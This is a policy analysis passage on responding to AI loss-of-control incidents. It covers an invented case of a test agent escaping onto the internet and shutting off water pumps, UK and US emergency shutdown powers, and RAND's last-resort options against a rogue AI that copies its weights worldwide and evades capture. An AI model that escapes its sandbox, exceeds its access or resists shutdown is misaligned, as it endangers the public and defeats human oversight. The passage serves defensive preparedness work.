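Under the first practice, a developer writes a policy for responding to defined scenarios and builds a way to enforce it automatically. Under the second, it sets criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and runs drills. But the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company must devise its own. One developer may rate as "severe" what another rates as "moderate", so an official who receives reports from both on the same night will struggle to rank them.

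Johnson reports that the guidance also recommends involving executives more in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This is sound for restarting, but it could delay a pause unless the automatic controls have already stopped the agent and the executive is deciding only about the wider project. Although reporting comes last in the table, the agencies tell developers to apply the practices throughout an incident. A water company, for example, would want to hear from the developer before recovery was complete.

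### An invented case: the water utility

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on a simulated network, and a configuration error gives the agent access to the internet. Shortly before 2 a.m., the agent breaks into a real water utility serving 200,000 people in Ohio, mistaking it for part of the test, and starts switching off pumps.

A shift supervisor at the utility sees the pressure falling, sends crews to run the pumps by hand and disconnects remote access. Under ICS, the supervisor is now the incident commander. Low pressure can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes and leaves hydrants short of water, so the city's emergency manager, the fire department and the state drinking-water regulator soon have their own decisions to make, and they form a unified command with the utility. The FBI joins because this looks like a cyber-attack, and CISA sends technical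 advisers.

At this point nobody in the room knows that AI is involved. An hour later the cloud provider traces the traffic to the developer, which joins the unified command by video. The first objectives might be:

- Keep safe water flowing to the hospital and enough pressure in the hydrants, with the pumps under manual control.
- Stop the agent, and account for every copy of it and every password it obtained.
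- Tell residents by 5 a.m. whether to boil their water.
- Save the agent's logs and the state of its machine before anyone deletes them.

ICS handles much of this well. The regulator and the utility give residents one message instead of two, the crews working the pumps get relief at 8 a.m., and someone is assigned to find more chlorine. Unified command also exposes conflicting objectives. The utility wants the developer to kill the agent at once, but the FBI wants the evidence preserved. The cloud provider may be able to satisfy both by disconnecting the machine from the network and freezing it.

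Speed is the most serious problem. Responders using ICS plan in shifts, but the agent could try thousands of passwords while the emergency manager drives to the command post. People cannot act fast enough to make the first decision to stop it, so someone must build that decision into the system beforehand. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control. These automatically cut connections, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. For an AI system that actively resists control, Gruetzemacher instead recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Responders may not know for hours which kind of incident they face, so it seems wise to use the circuit breaker in both cases, provided that crews can run the plant by hand, as they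 can at this utility.

The incident also has no single location. The pumps are in Ohio, the engineers in California and the servers perhaps in Virginia. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued at the NIST workshop that containing an agent depends more on what it has permission to do than on which part of a network it occupies. The utility would have to cancel the stolen passwords as well as block the agent's server, because a copy of the agent elsewhere could still use them. If the agent had broken into 40 utilities, ICS could give each its own commander, with a higher body to share out scarce pumps and crews. But all 40 commanders would need the same few engineers at the developer, and those engineers would only have to stop the agent once. It would be better to leave the water supply to the local commanders and put a single national team, such as the Cyber Unified Coordination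 Group, in charge of stopping the agent.

A private company holds the means to do that. The same was true in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon oil well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP sat in the unified command, and Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, said openly that the government could not push BP aside because it had nothing to replace the company with. Even so, federal law let the Coast Guard direct BP's clean-up. Whether any government could direct an AI developer in the same way depends on its emergency powers. Even if the developer joins voluntarily, a seat in unified command is worth having because it lets the company's engineers talk directly with the people running the pumps.

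The legal duty to report the attack is also weaker than one might expect. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. As of November 2026, the rule to put it into effect was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

### Which AI proposals use ICS

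Few of the AI proposals mention ICS or NIMS. DRJ's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*, which is advice for companies, names both among the sources of its crisis model. It recommends setting thresholds in advance and having a single crisis lead, separate from the technical incident commander. Gruetzemacher's framework mentions neither system. It takes its phases from NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, and its escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. It specifies which measures to take and that more drastic ones need higher authority, but not who would run the response.

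NIST's work follows the same cybersecurity tradition. The opening slides by Raunak and Cihon mention neither ICS nor NIMS. In November 2026 NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, which draws on input from more than 400 participants. The bulletin announcing the report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to SP 800-61 and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the next steps. The key practices also build explicitly on SP 800-61. The draft national cyber plan comes closer to ICS, since its coordination group resembles a unified command for federal agencies. The Chinese proposal, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, builds on China's "One Plan, Three Systems" framework from the early 2000s.

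Borrowing from cybersecurity is reasonable, because many control incidents will look like hacking and the people who handle them will know SP 800-61. But NIST wrote that guide mainly for an organisation dealing with trouble on its own systems, so it doesn't give an Ohio fire chief and a Californian developer a common chain of command. ICS does, and some technology companies already use a version of it. Google, for example, based its procedure for handling outages on ICS, so its engineers may already be familiar with the role of incident commander. The most useful next step would probably be to add a short annex to NIMS that defines where developers and cloud providers sit in the command structure, and to test it in a joint drill.

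### Britain's argument over lead departments

Britain does not use ICS. Its emergency services organise a response at strategic, tactical and operational levels, better known as gold, silver and bronze, and a senior police officer often chairs the strategic group at first. Few people dispute this arrangement, but there is disagreement over who should lead nationally.

The National Resilience Committee's proposal for a dedicated minister makes most sense when several emergencies happen at once, since no single department is responsible for the combination. Ministers and officials defend the system of lead departments, arguing that those departments have the expertise and the legal powers. The environment department, for instance, knows the water industry and can issue directions to water companies in a civil emergency, whereas a resilience minister would have to ask it to do so.

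If the invented agent had attacked a British utility, this defence would apply to the water supply but only partly to the agent. The technology ministry has the expertise, because it includes the AI Security Institute, but it has no comparable power to direct an AI developer. The environment department might assume that the technology ministry was dealing with the developer, while the technology ministry treated the incident as a water emergency. COBR could resolve this confusion at its first meeting, but the agent might have been running for hours by then.

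A new minister would bring no expertise or powers, so the government is right that the post alone would not solve the problem. But someone needs to decide beforehand that the environment department leads on the water, the technology ministry leads on stopping the agent, and the Cabinet Office settles any conflict between them. The Cabinet Office could make these decisions now. The best argument for the committee's minister is that a person with no other job would be more likely to make them.

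## Emergency legal powers over AI companies and models

Even if the technology ministry is in charge of stopping an agent, it needs a law that lets it give orders to the company running the agent, in case the company refuses to act or wants to wait for its lawyers. Britain already has a very broad emergency law, although Parliament passed it long before AI agents were a concern.

### How the Civil Contingencies Act works

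Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without waiting for Parliament. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to UK security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, illness, homelessness and destroyed property. It also includes disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event can happen abroad, as long as the threatened damage is in the UK.

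Anyone making the regulations must be satisfied of three things:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- It is necessary to make new provision to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency.
- The need is urgent.

The test of necessity is easier to meet than it looks, because ministers can satisfy it if existing law might not be effective enough, or if finding out whether it is would risk serious delay. The monarch normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If that would take too long, the Prime Minister or any Secretary of State can make them alone.

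Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can do. For example, they can ban an activity, requisition property, let a minister give spoken orders, and make it a crime to disobey those orders. Each provision must be proportionate. Regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and the heaviest penalties they can create are three months in prison and a fine from a magistrates' court.

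Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can amend or cancel them, and must return early if it is on a long break. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid, relying instead on public health law and the Coronavirus Act 2020.

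The Act is due to be reviewed again. In its July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office said it had launched a call for views on an "upcoming review". The review would be a good opportunity to settle how Part 2 applies to AI companies.

### Whether ministers could use it against an AI company

The Act's conditions look easy to meet in the earlier example of the agent that keeps opening circuit breakers across a region, because the agent is disrupting the energy supply, the emergency is already happening and the need is urgent. Ministers could make regulations allowing the technology secretary to order the developer to withdraw the model and the cloud provider to freeze the machine.

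The Centre for Long-Term Resilience nevertheless concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as Whittaker quotes it. Taken literally, that seems too strong for a blackout. But the think tank also worried about relying on companies' voluntary commitments, and the 2004 Act helps much less with that problem.

An AI emergency may be harder to prove than a blackout, which everyone can see. For example, a model might copy its weights to an unknown server and then do nothing. This might qualify under the Act, which covers a "situation" that "may cause" loss of life. But a minister would have to be satisfied that the threatened damage was serious, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. The Act gives ministers no power to demand those logs until they have made regulations, and the AI Security Institute could not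 demand them either. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the institute is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

Emergency regulations also cannot make anyone prepare, because they can be made only in an emergency and lapse after 30 days. They could not require a developer to build a shutdown procedure this year and test it next year. Drafting them during an emergency might also take too long. They must, for instance, name the parts of the country they cover and provide for an emergency coordinator in each region, which makes more sense for a fuel shortage than for a rogue agent. The Cabinet Office could save some hours by drafting regulations for an AI emergency now.

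### British and American proposals

TIME reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. The power to compel information would solve the problem of getting logs from companies. The power to restrict access would let officials direct a company to withdraw a model without first making regulations. But it would not affect models that the public cannot use, and some of the agents that escaped in 2026 were running in companies' internal tests.

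The Commons committee takes a broader approach. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment ("Power to stop"). Other gaps concern statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release. The think tank's powers are for emergencies, whereas the committee appears to want a power to stop models as part of permanent regulation. A permanent power would be more useful when a company and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether a model is safe, because it could be used before an emergency began. It would also need a regulator with enough expertise to win the argument, which Britain does not yet have.

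California's recommendations, published the same day as the committee's report, cover shutdown in more detail. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan that would require companies to develop independently verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, says the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The plan would cut the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents under SB 53 from 15 days to 48 hours.

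The most specific proposal in Washington, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. In November, three House members announced the SAFE AI Act, which would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

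The federal proposals differ on whether states could set their own AI rules. The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, possibly including any shutdown law that California passes.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Law |
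| Centre for Long-Term Resilience's powers | Think tank's proposal |
| Commons committee's power to stop | Recommendation to the government |
| California's shutdown order | Recommendation; legislators could introduce bills from 7 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced in the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline; bill text still to come |
| Senate power to block unsafe models | Draft under negotiation in September |

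Only the Civil Contingencies Act is in force. American officials have some power to act even without these bills, as the Trump administration did when it blocked an Anthropic model in June 2026. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Objections and safeguards

The American proposals do not make clear when officials could use the power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, argues that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" call for judgement and cannot be measured. This is true, but it is also true of the 2004 Act's "serious damage", and a precise trigger can force officials to wait. If a law required ten deaths, for example, they could not act until the tenth. It would be better to keep a broad standard and publish examples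 of what would normally meet it, such as a developer's failure to confirm within an hour that it has stopped an agent.

Graduated orders also make a vague trigger less worrying, because officials can give a mild order on weak evidence and go further if the evidence gets stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent will do £800 million of damage if an alarm is real, and that withdrawing the whole model would cost its other users £40 million. Withdrawal is worth it if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 40/800, or 5%. Suspending one customer's account might cost £1 million. If that would stop the agent just as well, it is worth doing at any probability above 0.125%, or above 0.25% if it would work only half the time.

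The AI Kill Switch Act distinguishes throttling, suspension and shutdown. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that California describes its plan as a system with several layers of intervention. But officials should be free to skip the milder steps, because an agent might respond to the first restriction by copying itself elsewhere.

Misuse of the power is a more serious worry. A government could shut down a model to punish a developer that had criticised it, or to help a competitor, and say that the evidence was classified. In Britain, supporters can reply that the 2004 Act already gives ministers very wide discretion, so a narrower law with specific tests might be easier for courts to police. This is a reasonable argument, but ministers have been reluctant to use the 2004 Act because it is so drastic, and they would probably use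 a narrower power more often.

Expiry dates help, but 30 days is a long time for a company whose customers can switch to a competitor in an afternoon. Judicial review also helps because the 2004 Act treats emergency regulations as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act, which lets courts strike them down if they breach human rights. But judges tend to defer to ministers on national security, and a full hearing could easily come after the order had expired. One solution would be for orders to take effect immediately but end after 72 hours unless a judge with access to the classified evidence confirms them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process but have not yet published the text that would provide it.

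A shutdown would also hurt people who depend on the model. An order could exempt hospitals and ambulance services, but if the danger comes from the model itself rather than a particular agent or customer, every exemption leaves some of that danger in place. Dependence is a bigger problem for Britain because so many of its services use foreign models. After members of the House of Lords called for a British kill switch, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the objection that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. Reducing that reliance is sensible but will take years.

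Finally, the shutdown might not work. Bureau of AI calls an order that nobody can carry out a "paper control", and recommends that companies record who can disable each system, how long it takes and what else breaks. California's answer is to make developers prove in advance that they can shut their systems down. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compared this with requiring businesses to have fire extinguishers. The comparison suits the duty to have a shutdown procedure, which is cheap and hard to object to, but it helps little with the controversial question of whether an official may use the procedure against the owner's wishes.

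### A model served from abroad

Suppose the model behind the grid agent runs on servers in California and the developer will not withdraw it. If a British grid company deployed the agent, ministers can approach the company, which could end the session and change its passwords. Ministers can also order British businesses to stop using the model and order internet providers to block the developer's website.

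None of this would help if the agent had escaped from a test in California and was breaking into the grid from outside. Blocking a website stops British users from reaching a model, but the agent can still reach British systems by sending its traffic through other addresses, so somebody has to stop it in California. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

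In October 2026 the British government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their systems. Whether such a power worked would depend mostly on what a company has in Britain. A developer with a London office and thousands of British customers would have a lot to lose by ignoring an order, but one with neither could ignore it. Even if that developer wanted to cooperate, it might spend the first few hours of an emergency asking whether American law allowed it to comply.

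The quickest way to stop the agent would probably be an American order. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a British minister could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to use it, and the two governments could agree in advance what evidence Britain would need to send. Britain would also need warning of American shutdowns, because an order from Washington or Sacramento could cut British hospitals off from a model without the British government being consulted.

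### An open-weight model already copied worldwide

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. After thousands of people have done so, an order to the developer achieves very little. Supporters of SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, accepted this limit. The bill required a shutdown capability only for models that developers themselves controlled, according to an analysis for the California Assembly meant to reassure open-source developers.

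Governments could still ask websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them, which would slow down casual users. Under the 2004 Act, ministers could also ban people in Britain from running the model. But the ban would mostly affect law-abiding users, and a copy in another country could go on attacking British computers. Defending those computers would do more good. The best time to use a legal power is before the weights are published, so the Commons committee lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap.

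A closed model that has copied its own weights around the world presents much the same problem, except that the model may be trying to avoid capture. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three last resorts for that situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found that none offered a reliable solution.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses disable computers below. Covering enough of the world would take many detonations. The pulses would wreck power grids that people need to stay alive, while some of the AI's computers would probably survive. A nuclear-armed country might also mistake the first detonation for an attack.

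A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage but would be very hard to carry out. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no single off switch, so their operators and governments would all have to cooperate, and the AI could keep operating on any network left running. A copy on a disconnected computer might carry on when the connection returned. The shutdown would also stop card payments and much of the communication that responders need.

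The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. One version would spread through networks and compete with the rogue system for computing power, and another would find and destroy it. This could be more precise than a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has shown that it would work against a capable opponent. The software would also have to spread through hospital and bank computers, and its makers could lose control of it too.

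These options look bad enough to strengthen the case for a power to act early, while one company can still stop the model. After that, a British minister could use the 2004 Act to disconnect some British networks from the rest of the world. That might protect a grid company that can run without the internet, but the model would still be there when the company reconnected.
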